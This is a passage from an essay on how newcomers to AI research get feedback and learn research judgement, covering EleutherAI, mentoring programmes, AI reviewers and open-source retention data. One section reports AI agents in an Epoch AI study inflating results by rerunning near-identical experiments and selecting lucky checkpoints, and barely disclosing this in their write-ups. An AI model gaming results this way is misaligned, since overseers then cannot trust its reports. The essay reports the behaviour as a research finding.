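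The more general habits probably carry over between fields. An advisor from physics or neuroscience could teach an interpretability student to distrust an early result, as Chekhov taught the Glasgow group, without knowing much about transformers. Collins also argues that new experiments always go through a stage when nobody fully understands them and scientists pass on some of the skills only by contact. On that view, beginners need contact with experienced researchers more in a young field than in an old one.

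But the physicists who wanted to build a TEA laser could visit someone who had one. A student who wants to detect deception in a language model can learn a lot about what fails from people who have tried. The student may not find anyone whose judgement about which approach will work has already proved right.

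## Learning judgement from peers, advisors and AI systems

A beginner who can't find anyone with proven judgement still needs to hear when an idea is bad. Advisors, mentors, strangers on a Discord server and now AI systems can all point this out. They differ in how quickly they answer, whether they explain their reasoning and which of the beginner's decisions they see.

| Route | How soon | From whom | With what reasons | Mostly about |
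|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Discord project | Minutes to weeks, or never | Whoever is in the channel | Written ones that anyone can dispute | Code, data, baselines, experiments |
| SOAR | Within five weeks | The mentor who planned the project | The mentor's own, plus the written plan | Experiments on a question already chosen |
| MATS | Weekly, with messages in between | A mentor, a research manager and other fellows | Mostly in conversation, over about three months | Experiments, pace and sometimes choice of project |
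| Doctorate | Days to years | An advisor and the rest of the laboratory | Partly by example | All of these, including whether the project was worth doing |
| AI system | Minutes | A language model | Long written ones | Whatever the learner asks about |

These are typical cases, but an active Discord server can easily be more helpful than an absent advisor. Nanda told Wiblin that the most famous doctoral supervisors are often the worst, because they have no time for their students or because they are good researchers but not patient teachers.

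### What a public channel can correct

In the projects that left good records, outsiders and newcomers mostly corrected work that was already under way. The people rebuilding Conjecture's sparse autoencoder removed a division that had misled its inventors, and a forum reader's question revealed how little data the ICA baseline had been given. Those records contain almost no examples of one member talking another out of a project. Khan, Schoelkopf and Belrose joined projects that others had chosen, SOAR's mentors planned their projects before the participants arrived, and Levoso seems to have decided on his own that his results would be boring.

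A crowd is more useful for finding bugs than for choosing problems. If twenty people read a piece of code and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a mistake, the probability that at least one of them notices it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. One is enough, because that person can point to the line and everyone else can run the code to check. When a member thinks a project isn't worth four months, the others can't test that by running code, so they can only weigh the opinion against their own.

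EleutherAI provides two counterexamples. It decided to build the Pile after a glance at the "abject horror" of average text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and its members spotted rotary embeddings early. A third comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the least time. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, original research in the contest's shared code produced Muon, a new method of adjusting a network's weights, which cut the training time by 21%.

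In all three cases people could find out quickly whether they were right. Anyone can see within an hour that a web crawl is full of junk, and the rotary test took days. The speedrun had a fixed goal, so contributors chose only how to reach it. Public channels therefore seem to work well for decisions that members can test within days, which occasionally include the choice of problem. The records may also understate how much the channels help, since a member who drops a bad idea after ten minutes of discussion doesn't write a paper about it.

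### Practising on other people's projects

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah addresses the same shortage of feedback that Nanda describes. The exercises give a researcher far more feedback than trying ideas would, though the feedback is worse.

In the first exercise, the student lists research ideas and a mentor scores each from 1 to 10. They then discuss the ideas they disagree about. It makes sense for the student to score the list privately beforehand, so that they can start with the largest disagreements, such as an idea the student scored 9 and the mentor scored 3. At three minutes each, a mentor can score twenty ideas in an hour, while trying them all at four months each would take more than six years.

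The second exercise is to watch what happens when somebody else tries an idea the student also had. This can be uncomfortable, but it takes no work, and people who brainstorm a lot have tens or hundreds of ideas for every one they try. Olah also suggests asking researchers how they pick problems, and reading the history of science to see why some people worked on important questions that their contemporaries ignored. For people who know the theory but haven't done much research, he recommends helping with someone else's project, which is easy to arrange on an open server. He describes his advice as a rough note based on his own experience and that of a few people he has mentored.

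In Nanda's version of guessing a mentor's answers, the student focuses on the reasons behind them. In *My Research Process* (2025), he advises students to repeat the mentor's argument in their own words and ask what they missed. A student who remembers only that the mentor preferred experiment A can't use that to choose between C and D. Nanda also recommends guessing a paper's methods and results before reading them, though he warns that published papers are a biased sample and many are flawed.

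In a reply that Olah added to his post, the researcher Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to mentors he respected, and that most of his good work was on ideas everybody had dismissed. Olah thinks there is a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored good advice and got nowhere are less likely to give advice.

A lurker has no mentor to predict but can predict the projects. When a team announces a plan, the lurker writes down what will happen, how likely it is and why, with a date for checking. A simple way to score the guess is

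score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the lurker gave and o is 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

GPT-NeoX-20B would have been good forecasting practice. EleutherAI rarely gives timelines, but it had publicly committed to releasing the model on 9 February 2022. Suppose a lurker had given an 80% chance that it would beat FairSeq's 13-billion-parameter model on LAMBADA. According to the results first announced, the lurker was wrong and scored 0.64. But those results came from the badly merged weights, and the same forecast scored 0.04 on the corrected results. Lurkers should probably check the results again a few months after an announcement.

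Lurkers can also practise choosing problems by predicting whether anyone outside the team will use the result. A lurker who expected the 20B model's checkpoints to attract as much interest as Pythia's would have been wrong, and could have started looking for the reason with the fact that anyone could download Pythia's. Outside interest is a crude measure of whether a project was worth doing, but lurkers can see it while they still remember the reasoning.

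Learning from predictions takes patience. If a lurker gives twenty predictions a 70% chance each, about 14 should come true, but anything from 12 to 16 is ordinary luck. Teams also abandon some projects without announcing it, so some predictions can't be scored. Old archives are less useful for practice when the reader already knows which projects became famous. A lurker can also be right for a bad reason without anybody noticing, unless they post the prediction and the reason in the channel.

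### Why twenty critics may count as two

When twenty people in a channel like a plan, their agreement is weaker support than it feels if they would all make the same mistakes.

Suppose n critics each estimate how good an idea is. Each critic's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two critics have correlation r. The sum of the errors contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ² each. Averaging divides the total by n², so the variance of the average is

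σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent critics it would be σ² divided by their number. The group is therefore as good as this many independent critics:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty critics with r at 0.5 count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9, independent critics. If each is typically off by 2 points out of 10, their average is typically off by about 1.4, compared with 0.4 for twenty independent critics. Recruiting more people barely helps, because the effective number never reaches 2 at that r. Three critics with r at 0.1 count as 2.5 independent critics, which is more than the twenty do.

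These values are illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured r on a research server, and doing so would be hard because r is the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. Twenty people may agree because they share a bias or because the idea is good. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally reliable. The formula matters much less for bugs, where one person who sees the problem can convince the rest.

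The correlation r between Discord project members' judgements of problems is probably fairly high, because they read many of the same papers and later commenters see what earlier ones wrote. The team could lower it by collecting ratings privately before anyone discusses the idea, or by asking someone from another field. Olah suggests looking for a neighbouring school of researchers with different taste and stating the strongest version of its view.

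An academic lineage has the same problem. Suppose a doctoral student shows a proposal to an advisor and nine of the advisor's former students, and their errors correlate at r = 0.8 because all ten learned the same assumptions. Together they count as about 1.2 independent critics. One equally good outsider with unrelated errors would add nearly as much information as all ten. The lineage may still be right, but the student can't find out by asking another member.

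Expert reviewers often disagree about the same paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. One expert's harsh opinion of a newcomer's work is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem.

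### What it costs to answer strangers

*Research Without Permission* is a personal account by a woman who came to AI after work that included technology products, a matchmaking business and relationship coaching. She applied for jobs and fellowships at several AI organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and got none of them. She posted her essays on her Substack, where regular readers encouraged her but never challenged a premise, so she couldn't tell whether she was making sense.

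Then she began posting in AI forums and in Discord and Slack channels, where strangers challenged her ideas, "Thoughtfully. Specifically. Sometimes critically." She loved it, and it made her want to learn more and write better. She trusted what they said because they had no reason to be kind to her.

Her essays were about trust and relationships between people and AI, so the strangers must have been questioning her ideas, not her code. That counts a little against the view that people in these channels mainly correct technical work. But she doesn't describe any objection, or an idea she dropped because of one, so we can't judge how good the criticism was. One commenter on her post only praised it, then mentioned unpublished methods of their own that "could work NOW" without explaining them, so anyone who wanted to help would first have had to find out what they were.

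Since 2025, language models have made it much easier to produce theories that need this kind of attention. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer eggsyntax, is a guide for people whom a chatbot has convinced that they have made a discovery. It advises them to use a new account to show the work to a different model, without saying whose it is, and to decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. If the idea survives, they should write down a prediction that could turn out false and run an experiment to test it. After that, they should ask scientists, who eggsyntax says are facing an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs.

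*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* helps people check whether an idea is valid and new. In the comments, one reader objected that a contribution also has to address a problem that other researchers care about. Another, who reviews conference papers, often sees results that are correct but uninteresting. eggsyntax agreed that importance matters, but called it fuzzier and more subjective and left it out of the guide, so the guide gives beginners no test for whether a problem is worth choosing.

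Experts protect their time by ignoring some messages. In *On ChatGPT Psychosis and LLM Sycophancy*, someone who often writes about the psychology of language models describes getting many messages from people whom ChatGPT has unsettled and learning to "tune it out". A commenter on eggsyntax's guide had used AI to organise a theory across several fields and felt crushed on reading the guide. They never heard back from the experts they contacted, who were "probably swamped", and eventually prepared the work for peer review because a reviewer would have to read it. The theory may have been bad, but nobody had told them that it was or explained why.

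Forums have responded with rules. LessWrong accepts posts written with AI help only if the author has added significant value and vouches for everything in them. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed trivial uses, while others claimed to have substantially edited posts that were mostly machine-written. In July 2026 the forum began trying automatic labels based on Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. These labels could help readers decide what to skip, but they can't help them judge whether an idea is good.

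EleutherAI doesn't appear to have published a rule about AI-written theories. It reports more than 200 active members a month, and it wouldn't take many theories to use up a lot of their spare time. As an invented example, if five arrived each day and somebody spent half an hour on each, reading them would take 75 hours a month. A newcomer who needed help with a real bug would be competing for the same hours.

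### Language models as reviewers

Language models could take over some of this work, since strangers can ask them for help as often as they like. Nanda told Wiblin that models are bad at expert-level work but good at junior-level work, which makes it much easier to enter a field. Models also tend to flatter people. Nanda's remedy is to tell the model that the work belongs to a friend who wants brutal honesty, so that the most pleasing answer is a critical one. One review he got of a blog post included a section on the post's "Air of Arrogance".

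Kirgis and colleagues tested AI reviewers as part of a larger experiment, in which they gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model built for tables is given unfamiliar data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented GPUs. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the agents' papers as if for a conference and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

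While working, each agent could get feedback from a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft, and from three outside reviewing tools. The AI reviews raised many of the same problems as the experts. For the first paper, the expert complained that the personality traits looked hand-picked, and the AI reviewer had also noted that the choice made for the "friendliest possible case". But the AI reviews listed serious flaws like this one alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight.

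A beginner with the same list would probably do no better. When a mentor says that one objection is fatal and the other nineteen can wait, the beginner learns how to rank objections, which the AI reviews didn't teach.

AI criticism led to some good work. After the personas paper first scored 3 out of 10, its agent ran several stronger experiments that the reviewer had demanded. It then tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. The sparse autoencoder team never published an equally fair test of ICA. More often, the agents responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool.

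This experiment doesn't show how accurate the AI reviewers were. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A learner can run a small check by giving the model one strong paper and one weak one, with the same harsh instructions and no hint of which is which.

Fifteen answers from the same model are also likely to be highly correlated. Nanda suggests asking several models and having one of them compare the answers. That should help, though models from different companies have learned from much of the same text and may share some mistakes.

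### When agents do the engineering

The agents did the engineering in both projects. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People had to fix only one technical fault for them, although nine of the eleven collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first hypotheses were also respectable and resembled the ones the papers' authors had started with, but the agents gave up on them too soon. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small or artificial datasets, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Knowing when to stop is part of research taste, and both agents judged it poorly.

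The study was small. The graders had already answered the questions their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. But when the researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a similar weakness. Their organisation, Epoch AI, asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper the models hadn't seen, and gave each 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, started to implement the published method, which was known to work, but abandoned it after several negative experiments.

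The first two models also made their results look better by rerunning nearly identical experiments and benefiting from chance. Suppose a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, so reporting only that run makes the method look like an improvement. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Epoch's agents had a score to raise, which may explain the difference.

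Owen and Bye expect progress to continue, and say recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) later tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

AI agents can now do much of the data scraping and cleaning that got Laurence Golding into EleutherAI. A project lead has less reason to give that work to a stranger who may disappear, and the stranger loses a chance to show they are reliable. Lurkers may also have fewer discussions to read when people take their bugs to a model in private instead of to the channel.

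Somebody still has to check what the agents produce. Owen and Bye's team had to check every result. A newcomer could rerun an experiment with new random seeds, or find out whether the rival method got the same budget. Both tasks are small and give quick feedback, but they are harder than scraping web pages because the newcomer has to know what a fair comparison looks like. Like the apprentices at the meat-wrapping machine, someone who only checks finished results may never see anyone choose a problem.

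Agents could also let newcomers run more projects. If a project that used to take four months took one, a person could find out whether an idea had worked twelve times a year instead of three. That would ease the shortage of feedback more than advice from strangers would. But an agent may abandon a good idea after five hours and report that it failed, and a beginner may believe the report. A beginner could guard against this by posting the plan in a public channel before the agent starts, so that others can point out problems such as a dataset that is too small.

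## Who stayed, who left and who was never counted

A newcomer who posts a plan in a public channel gets criticism only if somebody there has time to read it. EleutherAI relied on volunteers for this in its early years, and in 2022 Phang and colleagues described the drawbacks for the group.

Some members were keen on a project at first but gradually did less. They delivered their part very late or never, which slowed everyone else down. Phang and colleagues say the group had been lucky to have motivated members and well-known projects, and that in the long run it would have to find ways to reward good work. Newcomers can suffer too, because the volunteer who stops contributing may be the only person who understands the code a newcomer is trying to fix.

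Outsiders could also take an idea from the channels and publish it without credit, and a company with more computers could run the experiments sooner. EleutherAI responded by describing findings on its blog when it didn't plan a paper, and by citing its own tweets, including one of Biderman's about rotary embeddings. Phang and colleagues admit that this isn't always enough, but they accept the loss in return for the good that openness did. They don't say how often it happened. An established researcher can accept that loss more easily than a newcomer without credentials, who may have only one good idea to show an employer.

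Their last worry was dangerous information in open discussion, and their reply is that they rely on members to follow the community's norms. This is the weakest of their replies, because anyone can join and read the channels, and people who only read have no need to follow the norms.

### The lull of 2022

Phang and colleagues don't mention that the loss of volunteers had nearly ended the group a few months earlier. In its second retrospective, EleutherAI describes a "prolonged lull" from April to July 2022, after the release of GPT-NeoX-20B, when members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Leahy and Sid Black had left to run Conjecture. Ben Wang, who had helped train GPT-J, went to OpenAI, and so did Leo Gao. Stability AI hired most of the people who knew how to generate images from text. Louis Castricato was busy with CarperAI, a new lab for training models on human preferences,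 and Biderman spent much of her time on BigScience.

People joined projects elsewhere because more work was happening there, which left even less going on in the server. A newcomer that summer would have found the same open channels, but fewer projects to join and fewer experienced people to correct their mistakes. Safety research suffered in particular. So many alignment researchers had moved to Conjecture and OpenAI that EleutherAI could not do alignment work outside interpretability, although Gao still took part in the discussions.

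According to the retrospective, Leahy found that volunteers won't do boring work they don't want to do. Golding's month of scraping web pages is a counterexample, but the 20B model took the group about a year, much of it spent on tedious debugging.

Biderman also saw a problem with EleutherAI teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to use those skills for free. The better EleutherAI taught its volunteers, the sooner employers would want them. A research job was probably the best result a departing volunteer could have hoped for, but it left newcomers with one fewer person who could tell them that their experiment was bad.

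Biderman had offers from AI companies herself, but didn't think it would be right to stop working on open-source AI. She spent the summer planning how to revive the group. She believed that people came to the server to be near researchers at work, even if they never joined a project, so the research had to resume first. She opened the Pythia channel, persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run projects in the server, and helped past and present contributors find funding to work on EleutherAI part-time. The interpretability channel soon became so crowded that the group had to split it.

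### From volunteers to staff

When EleutherAI announced its institute in early 2023, it said that doing cutting-edge research on top of a 40-hour working week was "unsustainable for most contributors". By then, more than twenty regular contributors were doing research full time. Shivanshu Purohit, who had started by watching the server from a distance, became one of the institute's three leaders. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave and the design company Canva among the institute's funders.

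The recovery fits Biderman's theory that people follow the work. But Stability AI's support arrived at about the same time as the new projects, so it's hard to tell how much the projects would have achieved without the money.

Paying people also changed who was on the server. EleutherAI now has slightly more staff than regular volunteers and outside collaborators. Staff are more likely to be there next year, which helps a newcomer who needs advice over several months. But they have their own projects to finish, and teaching strangers may not be part of their job.

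### Why 200 out of 22,000 isn't a success rate

EleutherAI's server had more than 22,000 members in early 2023. In 2026 EleutherAI reported over 200 monthly active members and over 150 "community researchers". Dividing 200 by 22,000 gives 0.9%, but that isn't the share of newcomers who succeed.

The two figures are about three years apart and cover different kinds of people. Many of the 22,000 may never have wanted to learn research. In the server's first year, a bot in one channel let anyone make pictures from a line of text. It produced more than 35,000 images and, as EleutherAI recalled, surged in popularity twice after posts about it on Hacker News and Twitter. The 200 active members presumably include experienced researchers who trained elsewhere.

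EleutherAI doesn't define "active member" or "community researcher". An active member might be running experiments or just posting jokes. Community researchers outnumber regular volunteers and collaborators by more than ten to one, so most must take part only occasionally. The 142 people SOAR accepted in 2025 may make up a good part of that group.

Better definitions wouldn't be enough. Suppose λ people join a server each year, a share p of them become contributors, and each contributor stays active for T years. Once the server has been running for longer than T, the number of active contributors at any moment is

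A = λpT

After t years the server has M = λt members, if nobody deletes their account or leaves. The proportion of members who are active is therefore

A / M = pT / t

If 10% of newcomers to a two-and-a-half-year-old server become contributors and stay active for six months, 2% of its members are active at any moment. If they stay active for two years, 8% are. The success rate is the same in both cases, but the server looks four times worse in the first, even if its contributors left early because they had found research jobs.

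To measure p directly, EleutherAI would have to follow a cohort, such as everyone who joined in January 2025. It would ask them on arrival whether they wanted to learn research, what they had done before and how much time they had. After three months, a year and two years, it would check which of them had posted, received an answer, finished a task or co-written a paper. It would also have to find people who had left. The channels already contain some of this information, but nothing about people who never posted.

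Researchers have followed beginners on GitHub, the code-sharing site, in a similar way. *Newcomer OSS-Candidates* (2021) reports that 49% of them went on to join an open-source project, one whose code anyone can use and change. In a follow-up survey, 19 of 27 respondents (70%) said they had contributed to one. The survey was small and may have counted contributions differently, but the higher figure could also be due to successful people being more willing to reply. MATS's alumni surveys have the same weakness.

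### What Freenet's records show

The software project Freenet seems to have kept better records of its newcomers than any research server. Ian Clarke started it as a student to let people publish and read material online without censorship. In *Communal resources in open source software development*, Spaeth, Haefliger and colleagues (2008) studied the project's e-mails and code from 2000, its first year of development.

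| What people did in 2000 | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrote to the developers' mailing list | 356 |
| Tried to start a discussion there | About 277 |
| Got no reply to their first attempt and never wrote again | 29 |
| Gained the right to change the shared code | 26 |
| Read the list without writing | Unknown |

The 26 successful newcomers brought the number of developers to 30. They make up about 7% of the people who wrote to the list, but this isn't quite a success rate, because some of the others may only have had a question, and anyone who first wrote in December had little time to become a developer.

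AcaWiki's *Community, joining, and specialization in open source software innovation* summarises an earlier study of the same project by von Krogh, Spaeth and Lakhani, who asked which newcomers gained access. Those who did tended to follow what the researchers call a "joining script", in which they turned up in a recognised way, took part in the technical discussion, and then asked to join. People who departed from the script seemed less likely to get in. Some newcomers also offered a substantial new feature, usually based on something they already knew how to do.

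Spaeth and colleagues found that newcomers sent 23.4 messages on average before they got access. The messages were highly technical, such as suggested bug fixes or comments on somebody else's code. Golding and Prester got into EleutherAI in much the same way.

Freenet's newcomers could also get their mistakes corrected. A developer reviewed all code from people without access and accepted, changed or rejected it. Existing developers got the most attention, so those who had already got furthest had the best chances to learn. Spaeth and colleagues say their data don't show whether anyone learned.

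The work also depended on very few people. Four developers sent half of the e-mails, and four made 53% of the changes to the code. If these developers had left together, as several of EleutherAI's leaders did in 2022, newcomers would have lost a large share of the people who could answer their questions.

Research on other projects suggests that EleutherAI's trouble with volunteers drifting away is normal. In a review of research on open-source software, Crowston and colleagues cite a study of 120 fairly successful projects in which people most commonly took part for a month or less. Those who stay may wait a long time for responsibility. *Towards the First Code Contribution* (2024) cites research by Herraiz and colleagues, who found that volunteers usually took two to three years to get from a first e-mail to access to the code, while developers hired by companies got access almost immediately.

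Phang and colleagues' anecdote about beginners leading projects within weeks looks exceptional by comparison. It might still be true, since permission to change a shared program may be harder to earn than a role in a new experiment.

### How many had no credential?

Most of EleutherAI's best-known contributors were students or had technical jobs. Of the ten people whose reflections EleutherAI published after its first year, eight said they were studying or working in such a job, and the other two, Gao and Leahy, described themselves only as co-founders. But these were their positions after a year on the server, and Purohit had found his first stable job partly through friends there.

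The Pythia paper by Biderman and colleagues has 13 authors, eight of whom list a university or a company other than EleutherAI. The other five list only EleutherAI, but they may have held other positions. Biderman lists only EleutherAI on the 2022 paper with Phang, yet on the Pythia paper she also lists Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting company. According to Booz Allen, she joined as a data scientist after studying mathematics and philosophy. She also has a master's degree in computer science, according to Simon & Schuster's *Stella Biderman*. The title page of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper gives no affiliations for its 17 authors.

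These lists overlap a good deal and together cover only a small part of the community. Still, they suggest that when members said many of them lacked traditional credentials, they meant that many had no doctorate or research post in machine learning. Far fewer seem to have had no degree, no student place and no technical job. The server may have worked well for such people too, but the famous projects provide very little evidence of it.

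Horace He wrote after the first year that the people who stuck around had "nothing in common but an interest in pushing AI research forward". This is a good example of survivorship bias. Suppose 100 equally keen people join a server, and only the 20 with free evenings last more than a month. Free evenings determined who stayed, but someone who asks only those 20 could conclude that keenness did, because they won't hear from the 80 who were just as keen and left.

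### Free time, English and confidence

In one of the studies Crowston and colleagues review, people spent an average of 12 hours a week on open-source work, and project leaders spent 14. Added to a full-time job, that makes a week of more than 50 hours. Surveys found that companies paid as many as 45% of contributors, directly or indirectly. Someone who works two jobs or looks after small children could be an excellent researcher and still never have 12 free hours a week.

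People who are too busy to start are easy to overlook, even for researchers who study what keeps newcomers out. Steinmacher, Silva and colleagues (2014), in *A systematic literature review on the barriers faced by newcomers*, reviewed 20 studies and sorted the barriers into five groups: social interaction, previous knowledge, finding a way to start, documentation and technical hurdles. Social barriers, such as getting no answer on a mailing list, came up in 15 of the 20 studies, but this doesn't mean that three quarters of newcomers faced them. None of the five groups is about free time. The review covers people who had already decided to contribute, and most of the studies relied on the records of software projects, where someone too busy to start wouldn't appear.

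Language probably matters too. EleutherAI says its community covers more than 30 countries, and a written server may be easier than a laboratory for people who read English better than they speak it, because they can take their time over a message or translate it. But EleutherAI's members joke constantly, and a newcomer with good technical English might easily have missed that "this but unironically" was a proposal to start a project.

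Newcomers also need the confidence to be wrong in front of strangers. *A Methodological Framework for Socio-Cognitive Analyses of Collaborative Design* (2006) describes how newcomers to the programming language Python first watch the experts, then have to prove themselves by writing code in public. Clarke said of Freenet that anyone without the right skills would "very quickly be admonished for it", and he thought this helped people judge for themselves whether they belonged. It may also put off capable people who expect a humiliating reply. Crowston and colleagues describe research on Python which found that nearly all the effort of joining fell on the newcomer, so joining worked as a filter. Such a filter could select for boldness as much as for ability.

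Biderman wrote fondly in 2021 that people at EleutherAI don't stop to ask "who am I to try to do this". People who do ask that are probably among the lurkers. An early EleutherAI FAQ welcomed contributors "of all backgrounds and experience levels", but the group now asks learners mainly to observe. Confident beginners may be more likely to ignore that request than modest ones with the same ability.

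Some people have stronger reasons to stay quiet. They may fear harassment, or worry that an employer will find their early mistakes in a searchable archive. Many members use pseudonyms, which gives them some protection but makes it harder to claim their work when they apply for a job. Nobody knows how many people these fears keep away, because the records only include people who have posted.

Small changes may help. Steinmacher and colleagues cite research on Wikipedia in which rewording the first warnings sent to newcomers led more of them to contribute. For a few months, EleutherAI could randomly split its new members into two groups, showing one the usual request to observe and offering the other a small task and the name of somebody who will answer questions about it. If many more people in the second group finished a useful piece of work, that would show that some lurkers needed only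 an invitation to contribute.
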